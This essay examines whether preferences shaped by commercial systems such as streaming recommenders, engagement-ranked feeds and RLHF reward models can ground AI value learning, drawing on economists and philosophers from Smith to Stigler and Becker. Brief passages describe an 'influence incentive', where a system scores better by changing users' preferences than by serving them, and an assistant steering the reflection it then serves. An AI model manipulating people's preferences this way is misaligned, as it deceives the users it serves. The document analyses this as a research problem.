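# How commercial systems shape the preferences people express, and whether those preferences can ground value learning

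## Preferences, commercial systems and what value learning needs

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from evidence about them and acts on what it infers. Commercial systems produce a great deal of this evidence. These systems include markets, advertisers, recommenders and assistants whose operators earn money from what their users do. The operators collect clicks, purchases, ratings and conversations, and they also have some influence on the people they observe. It is an open question whether commercial systems change what people prefer or only how they express it. It is also unclear whether preferences formed under this influence can give a learning system a stable and legitimate target.

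Suppose a viewer sits down at nine in the evening to start a documentary series that a friend has praised. Her streaming service's home screen leads with a crime drama. She clicks on it, and when the first episode ends, the next one starts automatically. She watches four, gives up on a comedy after three minutes, and goes to bed after midnight without opening the documentary. The service now has a record of four complete episodes of crime drama and one abandoned comedy, but nothing about the documentary she had planned to watch.

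Rational choice theory is an economic model in which people pick whatever best satisfies their preferences. Under this model, we can infer from that record that she prefers the crime drama, because she picked it when both series were available. A preference inferred from what a person chooses or does is called a *revealed preference*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine learning researchers adopted this way of inferring preferences, usually allowing for a little noise in people's choices.

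Suppose the service sends her a questionnaire the next morning and she answers that she would like more documentaries. That is a *stated preference*, one that a person reports in a survey, a rating or an instruction. Her *reflective preference* is the one she would endorse after learning more and thinking about it, including about how it arose. She might learn how the service orders its home screen, remember how tired she was at work, and decide that she wants one episode and then bed. Her reflective preference can also differ from her questionnaire answer, since she might instead decide that she enjoys crime drama and just likes other people to think she enjoys documentaries.

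### How engagement becomes a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user. Such systems produce both film recommendations and social media feeds, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A company may care about revenue and whether customers return next month, but neither goal helps software decide which title to put first on a screen. Engagement does help, because clicks, watching time, replies and shares follow within moments of each decision. Narayanan gives this as the reason almost every social media platform ranks mainly by predicted engagement.

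Social media companies have disclosed enough for outsiders to follow the steps:

1. Software gathers a manageable set of candidates. On X, formerly Twitter, the set holds some 1,700 posts, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, who traced the code that the company published in 2025.
2. A model predicts, for each candidate, how likely the user is to react in each of several ways.
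3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the candidates by that score, removes some, and mixes in advertisements. The user's reactions then become data for the next round of predictions.

Most platforms predict engagement by answering a question that Narayanan phrases as "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?" *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical essay on feeds, calls this reasoning actuarial. An insurer sets a driver's premium using the records of drivers it considers similar to her, and a recommender predicts a viewer's engagement in much the same way.

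*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) separates a platform's predictions of how people will react to a post from its weights, which are judgments about how much each reaction is worth. In March 2023 X's formula gave a reply 13.5 points, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. In an invented example, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.02 × 13.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.32. A second post, with a 0.1% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like, scores about 0.21, so it ranks lower even though it is four times as likely to be liked. Facebook at one time weighted a reshare at 30 times a like and in 2020 cut the reshare weight to 1.5, so the same predicted behaviour produced a different feed.

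X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions in the notes to the code it released in May 2026, including blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights. In the 2025 code, all thirty weights default to zero, and the company sets the real values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer could therefore establish which reactions X predicts but not which ones it rewards.

YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because ranking by clicks had led to many misleading thumbnails. Its researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained on completed watches rather than thumbs-up buttons or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on completed watches. Narayanan objects that signals of this kind capture quick, automatic reactions, including the time people spend on videos they later regret, and *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions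 on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the same objection. Both rely on general psychology here, so the objection is a reason to suspect that the viewer may regret her four episodes, but it doesn't establish that she does.

People pay more attention to items near the top of a list, so the software has to estimate how much a click reflects interest in the title and how much it reflects the title's position. Even a perfect correction for position would not show how much the click was worth to the person who made it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures that value as the extra engagement that recommendations generate. The paper treats higher retention as a likely sign of greater consumer welfare, but its model covers only choice. If a viewer stays up late for an episode she would have skipped with a cruder recommender, the measure counts that episode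 as a gain, whether or not she was better off for watching it.

### How comparisons become a reward model

Assistants such as ChatGPT learn partly from a different signal, people's judgments about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to maximise a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. Nobody can write down such a rule for helpful answers, so developers learn one from these judgments and call it a *reward model*. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers first train a language model that can follow questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

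Fitting the reward model usually relies on a formula by Bradley and Terry from 1952. If *r(A)* and *r(B)* are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r(A)*) / (exp(*r(A)*) + exp(*r(B)*)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Adding ten points to both answers doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out. An annotator who picks the better of two bad answers supplies the same data as one who picks the better of two good ones.

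Developers know that the score is a stand-in. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of reasoning models, calls it a proxy for the quality of a response, and Lambert warns that optimising hard against such a proxy can go wrong. He also notes that the method is now only one part of what follows a language model's initial training. Developers increasingly use tasks with checkable answers as well, and human comparisons matter most for style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

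Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class direct comparisons as stated preferences, but researchers model them with nearly the same mathematics they use for behaviour. The usual model of noisy choice makes the probability of choosing an option *c* proportional to exp(β × expected utility of *c*). At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A researcher can therefore treat the viewer's click and an annotator's comparison alike, and neither equation has a term for how the preference formed.

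### What value learning could aim at

Value learning extends the same idea. In inverse reinforcement learning, one of its main techniques, a system observes behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it, so nobody has to specify human values in advance. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the question of what to aim at remains, because somebody must still decide whose behaviour to learn from and what to take from it. Facts about what people do cannot by themselves settle what a system ought to do. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets, which the viewer's case helps to tell apart.

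| Target | What the system does | With the viewer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Keeps playing episodes because she once said "play the series" | Literal obedience, as when King Midas got the golden touch he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Stops when she has fallen asleep | Intentions can rest on error or aim at harm |
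| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Leads with crime drama again | Behaviour can diverge from what is good for her |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Offers what she would pick if she knew how the evening would end | The system must correct the data it observes, and harmful aims can survive the correction |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Protects her sleep | Her interest alone does not settle what she may do or what others are owed |
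| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Keeps to agreed limits on exploiting compulsive viewing | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. His objections to revealed preferences matter most here, because engagement data are among the largest stores of such preferences. One practical objection is that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that computer scientists had already analysed formally. Another is that behaviour offers little guidance about situations people seldom meet, such as emergencies.

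The deeper objections are philosophical. Gabriel sees no clear reason to give revealed preferences authority over what an AI system does. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction, extreme impatience or a wish to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and a system that simply counted these would restrict other people's freedom. Gabriel also draws on the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may come to want little. Philosophers call a preference that has adjusted to the available options an *adaptive preference*. A system that served such people's limited wants would prolong their deprivation.

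These objections apply even when the learning system did not shape the preferences. Sen's deprived person adapted to her circumstances before any software observed her. The viewer's case differs because the company that infers her preferences also arranges the screen on which she forms them, and earns money from the outcome. In Gabriel's list, informed preferences come closest to an answer. For a preference to be reflective, she must also still endorse it when she knows where it came from.

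### Four things a system can change

The service could have brought about the viewer's evening in several ways, and they differ in what they imply about her.

A commercial system can change the options it shows. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports experimental evidence from Netflix and includes a model of this. In the model, each user has a fixed utility for every title, and a recommendation adds a bonus to the title the service puts forward. Suppose a documentary is worth 5 to a viewer and a crime drama is worth 4, and the service recommends the crime drama, which adds a bonus of 2. She watches the crime drama because its total is now 6. Without the recommendation she would have watched the documentary, but her underlying ranking is the same in both cases.

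A commercial system can change a viewer's beliefs about her options. Netflix and Spotify found that giving a reason for a recommendation makes it more persuasive, according to Narayanan. If she chose a crime drama because a label led her to think it told a true story, an accurate label might change her choice.

A recommender can change how a user ranks the same options, which is a *preference shift*. After two months of watching crime drama, she may come to rank it above documentaries even when she is offered both with a fair description of each. Recommenders show users unfamiliar material to learn whether it interests them, and Narayanan allows that this may give users new interests.

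The service can also change how it records her ranking. If it switches from counting clicks to counting minutes, an episode that plays while she sleeps counts as evidence that she likes it. Users can distort the record as well. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models groups who agree to rate items highly that they would otherwise have rated at zero, so the recorded ratings differ from their true preferences. A platform that earns by total engagement earns more under this scheme than under honest ratings.

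All four changes can lead to the same click. To isolate a change in preference, an experimenter has to offer the same options with the same information, away from the service's layout, and compare the person's choice with an earlier one. Even this doesn't fully separate a change in preference from a change in belief. A viewer who tries crime drama for the first time and enjoys it may have learned that it suits tastes she already had, which is a change in belief, or she may have acquired a new taste, and her new ranking of titles would look the same in either case.

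### Three requirements on a target

These changes call for different remedies. Better measurement can fix a bad record, and accurate labels can correct a false belief, but a shift in preferences changes what the system is meant to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this as a problem for any attempt to align an AI system with one person's preferences, because it is unclear what alignment with those preferences means once they change.

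A target for value learning therefore has to meet three requirements. First, it must be measurable often enough to train a system on. Second, it must be independent of the system that pursues it. Otherwise the system could score better by changing the person than by serving her, which formal work calls an influence incentive. Third, it must have authority, meaning that it counts as a reason to act for the person whose preference it is. Independence is a matter of degree. A good language tutor would fail a strict version of the requirement, because the tutor's pupils come to want different books. A milder version allows the system to change the target, provided that it gains nothing by doing so.

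The viewer's watching time is easy to measure because the service logs it automatically, but it is not independent of the service, which chose the first title and started the next three episodes. Its authority is also doubtful, because the next morning she may well deny that last night's viewing is a reason to offer her four more episodes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* provides some evidence for this doubt, finding that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm had selected for them.

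Her answer to the questionnaire has a better claim to authority, but it is harder to obtain and use. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) finds existing ways of eliciting such preferences either too narrow or incomplete, and reports that researchers know little about how users weigh one value against another. Her answer is also not fully independent of the service if she gives it after months of seeing its recommendations.

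Suppose that before joining a streaming service, a subscriber wrote down twenty films she wanted to see. The service can read the list but can't change it. Five years later she has lost interest in half of the films, for reasons unrelated to the service. The list is still measurable and independent of the service, but it no longer gives her a reason to watch those ten films. Comparisons by paid annotators have a similar weakness for her. Developers can collect many of them from people her streaming service has never influenced, but they reflect other people's preferences.

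Her reflective preference has the strongest claim to authority but is the hardest to measure, because it is what she would endorse under conditions that rarely hold. It can also be influenced. If she reflects with the help of an assistant whose operator profits from one conclusion, the assistant may help produce the preference it then serves.

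## Social theories of how markets form wants and sympathies

Long before recommender systems existed, philosophers and economists were arguing about whether sellers create the wants they serve. Some think commerce changes what people want, others think it changes whom they care about, and a few suspect it changes only how people behave when others are watching. A record of purchases or clicks means something different under each view.

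### Smith on dependence, sympathy and admiration

Adam Smith's argument about dependence starts from feudal Europe. As Schmidtz explains in *Adam Smith on Freedom*, a serf lives where his lord tells him to, sells his harvest to the lord at the lord's price, and needs the lord's permission to leave. The lord can demand obedience in everything because he can take away the serf's whole living. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith contrasts the serf with a tradesman who serves a hundred or a thousand customers. Schmidtz describes the tradesman's freedom as "depending on many, yet being at the mercy of none". Each customer supplies a small part of his income, so he has to please them in general, but no single customer can ruin him.

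The argument holds only if there are many customers and a real chance to leave. Smith warned that dealers always have an interest in narrowing competition, and Schmidtz adds that when merchants buy privileges from rulers, ordinary people are again at the mercy of lords. A video maker with a million viewers may be in a similar position if her whole income comes through one platform, because the platform can dictate to her even though no single viewer can. Smith's premises also leave open where customers' wants come from. A tradesman who has escaped his lord still gains by persuading his customers to want what he already has in stock.

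In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith uses "sympathy" to mean fellow-feeling with any emotion, not only pity. It arises when a person imagines herself in someone else's situation. She approves of a man's anger if she finds she can share it to the same degree. He wants her approval, so he calms his anger to a level she can share. With practice, people learn to judge their own conduct as an impartial spectator would.

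Trade could widen sympathy by changing who deals with whom. Garnett's *Against Benevolence* draws on Smith's comparison of Highland clans with commercial countries. Clan families lived close together for common defence, and a chieftain regarded the poorest man of his clan as a cousin. In commercial countries, where the law protects everyone, relatives scatter and sympathy between distant relatives weakens, while people grow attached to colleagues, neighbours and trading partners. Smith also thought that people sympathise most with those who resemble them, as a farmer does with a servant he considers almost his equal. On this view, trade that made employers and workers less alike would reduce sympathy between them, however often they met.

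Some exchange needs no sympathy. Smith thought a "mercenary society", whose members cooperate without affection because they are useful to one another, could survive but would be less happy. He also doubted that decent treatment of strangers depends on feeling for them. He imagines a humane European who would lose sleep if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after an earthquake killed a hundred million people in China, provided he had never seen them. Yet the man would refuse, out of conscience, to sacrifice those people to save his finger. Garnett suggests that travel or trade might have strengthened the man's feeling for them. This is a reasonable extension of Smith, but the story does not show it.

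Besley and Ghatak (2026), in *Moral Sentiments in Market Economies*, argue that the firms people work for and the products they can buy shape their values, and that those values then affect how firms behave.

Smith's worry about wants comes from the same psychology. Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Smith* explains that people enjoy sharing others' joy but not their sorrow, so they approve too much of the successful, and the poor hide their condition. Smith called the disposition to admire the rich "the great and most universal cause of the corruption of our moral sentiments". His example is a poor man's son who admires the rich, works all his life for what they have, and discovers in old age that he has been chasing trinkets. Smith still thought the illusion was useful because it keeps people industrious.

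Smith's phrase "most universal" is not a careful ranking, since elsewhere in the same book he calls faction and fanaticism by far the greatest corrupters, as the IEA's *Corruption according to Adam Smith* points out. People admired kings and nobles long before commercial society. Commerce adds goods with which an ordinary person can hope to attract the same admiration.

### Rousseau on wants that depend on opinion

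In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagines early humans who live mostly alone and can meet their few needs without help. Once they settle together, they begin to compare themselves, and each wants the others to look at him. Farming and metalworking then make everyone depend on other people's labour. People now need a good reputation to survive, not only to feel important, and they benefit from seeming to have qualities they lack.

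Rousseau distinguishes *amour-propre*, a concern for one's standing, from *amour de soi*, a concern for one's own preservation. The wants that come from *amour-propre* are artificial because a solitary person would not have them. They are also hard to satisfy by producing more goods, because a household that buys a carriage to stand out will not stand out if every other household on the street buys one too.

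Smith and Rousseau describe ambitious people in much the same way but disagree about the remedy for their alienation. Schmidtz cites E. G. West's comparison of the two, in which Rousseau traces alienation to economic interdependence and exchange based on private property, while Smith treats property and wealth as conditions for escaping it. Rousseau admits that his solitary human is a conjecture, so we cannot learn from his account how many of our wants would survive outside society.

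His distinction applies to statements as well as purchases. If the streaming viewer asked for more documentaries only to impress people, a system that gave her questionnaire answer more weight than her late-night click would learn the artificial want.

### Gentle commerce and its rivals

Other writers of the period thought that concern for reputation did people good. Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that commerce and gentle manners almost always go together, and that commerce softens barbaric ways. Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, found that writers of the time rarely explained how commerce had this effect. The most detailed account he could find was in Samuel Ricard's book on commerce, first published in 1704. In Ricard's account, a merchant learns to be honest, prudent and reserved because he needs credit, which depends on his reputation.

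Ricard says the merchant flees vice, or at least looks decent, because a scandal would damage his credit. If commerce has changed only his appearance, he still has his old preferences and will cheat when nobody can find out, whereas if it has changed his character, he will be honest even then.

Hirschman calls Montesquieu's view the *doux-commerce* (gentle commerce) thesis and contrasts it with three others. According to the self-destruction thesis, markets need trust and honesty that older communities supplied, and the pursuit of self-interest weakens both. According to the feudal-shackles thesis, commerce has too little effect because aristocratic institutions and values hold it back. According to the feudal-blessings thesis, which Hirschman finds in Louis Hartz's work on American liberalism, a country without a feudal past suffers because it never develops the diversity of ideas that liberty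 needs.

Hirschman thinks that more than one of these views can hold in the same place at once. Trading produces trust and empathy, but it also spreads calculation into the rest of life, so the moral basis of capitalism is "constantly depleted and replenished at the same time". This is plausible, but it fits any outcome until someone specifies when depletion will exceed replenishment. Hirschman accepts that if social science embraces complexity, it may have to give up some of its claim to predict. In *Moral Views of Market Society*, Fourcade and Healy reviewed later scholarship and found that the rival views persist, both as theories of market society and as moral arguments about it.

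Hirschman's explanation for economists' neglect of gentle commerce is that social ties can form only where real markets depart from the ideal of perfect competition. In that ideal, large numbers of anonymous buyers and sellers take the price as given, and nobody bargains or gets to know anybody. This also reveals a tension between Smith and Ricard, because Smith's tradesman is freest when he has many interchangeable customers, while Ricard's merchant learns his manners from people who will remember him.

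Georg Simmel, a German sociologist whom Hirschman quotes at length, thought that competition brings people closer. Rival sellers compete for a customer's favour, so each of them studies her. Competition can then achieve "what usually only love can do", discerning a person's wishes before she is aware of them. Simmel admired this ability, and developers of recommender systems are trying to build it. But a seller who creates a wish will also seem to have foreseen it, and Simmel's praise applies only to sellers who detect wishes the customer already has.

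### The culture industry

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers in exile in the United States, thought that the entertainment industry created much of the demand for its own products. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), they reject the defence that film and radio companies only give the public what it wants. They argue that a few large firms control what people can see and hear, sort the public into types and make a slightly different product for each. People come home from repetitive work wanting amusement that takes no effort. Formulaic films provide it, and people who watch them learn to expect the formula. The companies then cite this expectation as demand, in what Horkheimer and Adorno call a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need".

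According to the argument, audiences may like the films, but if the films helped to produce that taste, it is not independent evidence that the companies chose well. Hayek later made a strong objection to a similar argument by Galbraith.

The argument is weakest in its evidence about audiences, because Horkheimer and Adorno mostly analyse the entertainment itself and infer its effects from its content. Adorno later described some data in *Free Time*, a 1969 lecture. His institute had studied how Germans responded to coverage of the wedding of Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands. Many people had followed the wedding with interest, but when interviewers asked about its political importance, they judged it soberly. Adorno concluded that people consume what the industry offers with a kind of reservation. By the same reasoning, four completed episodes do not show that the viewer has taken on the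 tastes that the home screen encourages.

### Marcuse on false needs

Herbert Marcuse, who had worked with Horkheimer and Adorno, went further in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), arguing that some needs are false even when people sincerely feel them and enjoy satisfying them. He defines a need as false if particular social interests impose it on a person to repress him and it perpetuates toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He includes most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. In his view, only vital needs, such as food, clothing and housing, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

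Marcuse defines a false need by both its origin and its effect. A man may work overtime to buy a new car every two years because advertisers taught him to want one, and wanting it stops him from asking for shorter hours. For Marcuse the need is false because it keeps him subordinate, however much he enjoys the car. Such a need resembles an adaptive preference, except that the man has learned to want more rather than less.

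Marcuse saw the danger in calling other people's needs false, since doing so claims to know better than they do. He denies that any tribunal may rightly decide which needs people should develop and satisfy. He argues that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves, but only when they are free to give their own answer, which they are not as long as others indoctrinate and manipulate them.

This protects people from experts but makes the theory hard to use. If a woman says she has thought about her need for a new car and endorses it, Marcuse can reply that she was not free when she did. Without some independent sign of freedom, he could say this about any endorsement, so no answer she gave would count against his theory. He also admits that he cannot easily explain how people under effective domination could free themselves.

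One way to repair Marcuse's account of false needs is to state in advance what freedom requires. A researcher could tell people how a company promoted a product, keep them away from the promotion for a month, let them try alternatives, and then ask again whether they want it. If they still did, that would be good evidence that the need was their own. This makes Marcuse's idea something close to a reflective preference. But the test omits the other half of his definition, whether a need perpetuates injustice, because deciding that also requires a theory of justice.

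### The dependence effect and Hayek's reply

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, avoids the question of which needs are false. The economist's target is a common defence of economic growth, and his argument runs as follows:

1. Defenders of ever-higher production justify it by the urgency of the wants it satisfies.
2. A want can support this defence only if production did not create it.
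3. As a society grows richer, production creates more of its wants, passively when people imitate their neighbours and actively through advertising.
4. Satisfying these wants therefore does not show that higher production makes people better off.

Galbraith argues that the wants production satisfies can't justify it if production also creates those wants. He doesn't object to the wants being frivolous. If demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts every morning, he writes, there would be every reason to find him shirts. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each shirt stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needed more shirts or fewer demons. Galbraith also compares people who defend production this way to a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

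Suppose a household has 80 of the 100 things it wants. Ten years later it has 100 things, but new products and advertisements have raised the number it wants to 125, so it still has 80% of what it wants. If its well-being depends only on that share, the extra goods have not made it better off. Galbraith has this possibility in mind when he concludes that welfare may be the same at a higher level of output. The household is better off, however, if each thing also brings some enjoyment of its own.

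Galbraith's main evidence that producers create wants is how much they spend trying to do so. A later edition of his book puts American advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987. This shows that firms expect to gain from advertising, but a cereal company can gain by drawing customers from a rival without making anyone want more cereal.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepts that people learn most of their wants from others and that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he denies that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before someone wrote them, and his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools deliberately teach children to like poetry. If wants created by production did not matter, literature and every other art would have little value.

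Hayek also distinguishes influencing a want from determining it. Every producer tries to shape what consumers want, but so do its rivals, and consumers also learn from one another. Together the producers form one part of the environment in which tastes develop, and no single producer controls the result. He concedes that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

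Hayek is right about premise 2 as Galbraith states it, because a want can matter to a person even if it did not originate with her. But his examples do not restore premise 1. A reader can defend her taste for Austen by pointing out that she rereads the novels, would recommend them to a friend, and is glad someone introduced her to them, all of which is evidence beyond the fact that she wanted a novel and got one. A narrower version of Galbraith's claim therefore survives. When a producer helped create a want, satisfying it is weak evidence that the producer has done any good, and other evidence is needed to show that it has.

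Market prices cannot show why people want a product. Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* explains how prices let people coordinate while knowing very little. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that the price has risen, not whether someone has found a new use for tin or a mine has closed. Hayek considers this a great strength of the system. But it also means that prices leave out what Galbraith wants to know, since a higher price for cereal looks the same whether hunger or an advertising campaign raised the demand. A log of clicks likewise doesn't show what made people want the things they clicked on.

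Hayek's distinction between influence and determination also applies less well to recommenders than to cereal. He argues that even if each consumer were under pressure from only one producer, the example of other people would soon offset it. On a social media feed, however, the operator's software also chooses which other people's examples a user sees. Users still have friends, rival services and tastes of their own, so the operator does not determine what they want, but it has an incentive to influence their wants whenever it would gain from even a partial change.

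### Zuboff on behavioural data

Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that selling predictions gives companies a reason to intervene in what people do. Digital services collect more data about behaviour than they need to improve the service, and she calls the excess "behavioural surplus". Companies use it to predict what people will do and sell the benefit of those predictions to advertisers and other business customers. These customers pay more for more reliable predictions, so the companies collect more data and eventually find that they can predict behaviour most reliably by steering it.

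One of Zuboff's main examples is *Pokémon Go*, a mobile game in which players walk around real places to catch virtual creatures. Businesses paid the game's developer to make their premises attractive locations in the game, so that players would come in. The game gave players a new reason to visit a restaurant without having to change their taste in food, which is a change in options rather than a preference shift. Zuboff's account is mostly about changes in behaviour like this one, and a company could do everything she describes without changing its users' underlying preferences.

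Cory Doctorow argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the industry's sales pitch too seriously, since advertising companies have reason to exaggerate their powers of persuasion. In his view, data mostly help them find people who are already open to an offer, and new methods of persuasion lose their force as people get used to them. He attributes the companies' power to monopoly, which makes people dependent on one supplier. For example, a dominant search engine can mislead people about what is available because so few of them look elsewhere.

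High sales among the people an advertiser targets cannot settle the dispute. If a company shows refrigerator advertisements to people whose refrigerators have just broken, many will buy a new refrigerator, and most would have bought one anyway. A researcher would have to withhold the advertisements from a random half of the targeted group and compare purchases, then test both halves again after the campaign ended to tell whether the advertisements had changed preferences. The other theories also lead to testable predictions, though some need an extra assumption.

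| Theory | What a study could check | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Smith on dependence | Sellers with many buyers give in less to any one buyer than sellers with a single buyer | Both give in equally |
| Smith on admiration | People judge the same conduct more kindly when a rich person is responsible | Wealth makes no difference to the judgment |
| Rousseau | People want a status good less when nobody will see them with it | Demand stays the same in private |
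| Montesquieu, if commerce changes character | Experience of trade makes people more honest even when nobody can catch them | They are more honest only when their reputation is at stake |
| Horkheimer and Adorno | People who watch formulaic films come to prefer them to equally accessible alternatives | Their later choices match those of people who did not watch |
| Marcuse, with the conditions of freedom stated in advance | People disown many promoted wants after learning how companies promoted them and spending time away | They still endorse these wants |
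| Galbraith | As output and advertising grow, wants keep pace and satisfaction stays flat | Satisfaction keeps rising with output |
| Hayek | Rival sellers and other consumers offset much of any one seller's influence | One seller's influence lasts despite both |
| Zuboff | Companies with more behavioural data can change behaviour more | Extra data improve predictions but not the ability to change behaviour |
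| Doctorow | Most targeted buyers would have bought without the advertisement | Random withholding greatly reduces purchases |

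## Arguments over whether a shaped preference still has authority

Evidence that an advertising campaign created a want does not by itself show that the want should count for less. Every preference has causes, including preferences worth having, such as Hayek's taste for Jane Austen. If having a cause discredited a preference, no preference would have authority, and a learning system would have nothing to aim at. A critic of commercial influence therefore has to say which causes undermine a preference, and why.

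### Adapting without noticing

The best-known answer, in Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster used such adaptive preferences to argue against the utilitarian view that policies should satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so Elster finds it hard to justify keeping them from him by citing his preferences.

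If people adapted completely to whatever they had, every policy would satisfy them, and a utilitarian would have no reason to choose one over another. Even if they adapt only in part, it seems wrong to say that Aesop's fox does as well without the grapes as with them. Similarly, if a streaming service dropped most of its documentaries, subscribers who then lost interest in documentaries would look content with a catalogue of crime drama.

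Elster objects only to some kinds of adjustment. A Stoic or a Buddhist may set out to want only what he can have, which Elster calls *character planning*. A runner who injures her knee, takes up swimming and works at enjoying it is doing something similar. But the fox's wants change "behind his back", through a drive he doesn't notice. Elster also thinks deliberate self-shaping has limits. People who try hard to be spontaneous, for example, usually fail.

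It is hard to say what separates the fox from the runner. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that both changes have causes, so causation can't be the difference. Awareness alone can't be the difference either, since hunger and sleepiness also arise without anyone deciding to have them, and nobody thinks they threaten a person's autonomy. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks at the resulting preferences and argues that only the planner's are coherent. The fox presumably still likes ripe grapes in general, which fits badly with his scorn for these ones.

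Colburn proposes that the fox's preference has a *covert* explanation, one that would stop explaining the preference if the fox knew about it. The fox cannot think "I find these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour for that reason. The runner, by contrast, can say that she swims because of her knee and enjoy it just as much.

### Deprivation and the risk of insult

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people who adapt to poverty and subordination. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier and thought they had learned to expect little. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished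 women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who had not protested about their living conditions until a government programme encouraged them to discuss the subject. They then demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

These cases differ from the fox's because he once wanted the grapes, while a person born into deprivation may never have wanted what she lacks. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* therefore treats Elster's sour grapes as only one form of adaptation. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that a government should look at how satisfied people are and also at what they are able to do and be, for example whether they can eat enough and move about safely.

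Serene Khader objects to how easily outsiders make this diagnosis. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that a woman who defers to her husband may have thought hard about her situation and chosen the best option open to her. Deference may protect her home, her children or her standing in the village, and she might stop deferring at once if she could protect them another way. Calling her preference adaptive, if that means she cannot think for herself, insults her and gives officials an excuse to ignore her.

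Khader still uses the term, but for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, were formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. She wants aid workers to make that judgment with the people concerned. Her objection also matters for inferring preferences from behaviour, because a woman who has come to believe in deference and a woman who defers as part of a bargain will act alike until someone offers them a better option.

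### Whether an advert changes tastes at all

Economists came to the same problem through advertising. Suppose a buyer values a pair of running shoes at 4 before he sees an advert and at 9 afterwards, and he pays 6 for them. The purchase loses him 2 by his first valuation and gains him 3 by his second.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, deny that his tastes have changed. On their theory, people don't ultimately want the goods they buy. They combine goods with time, skill and knowledge to produce the things they do want, such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music. If *x* is the quantity of a good and *A* is the advertising for it, the household produces

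*Z* = *g(A)* × *x*

of what it wants, where *g* rises with advertising. Each unit of *Z* then costs the household *p/g(A)*, the price of the good divided by what one unit of the good yields. Suppose the buyer wants prestige, will pay 1 for each unit of it, and believes before the advert that the shoes yield 4 units. At a price of 6, prestige costs him 1.50 a unit, so he doesn't buy. The advert convinces him that they yield 9 units, the cost falls to about 0.67, and he buys. His taste for prestige is the same throughout.

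Stigler and Becker explain acquired tastes in a similar way. A person who listens to a lot of good music becomes better at appreciating it, so each hour gives her more enjoyment, and she listens more without any change in what she ultimately wants. They extend the argument to heroin. In their model, a user who correctly foresees the harm and takes the drug anyway is better off than if someone had stopped him.

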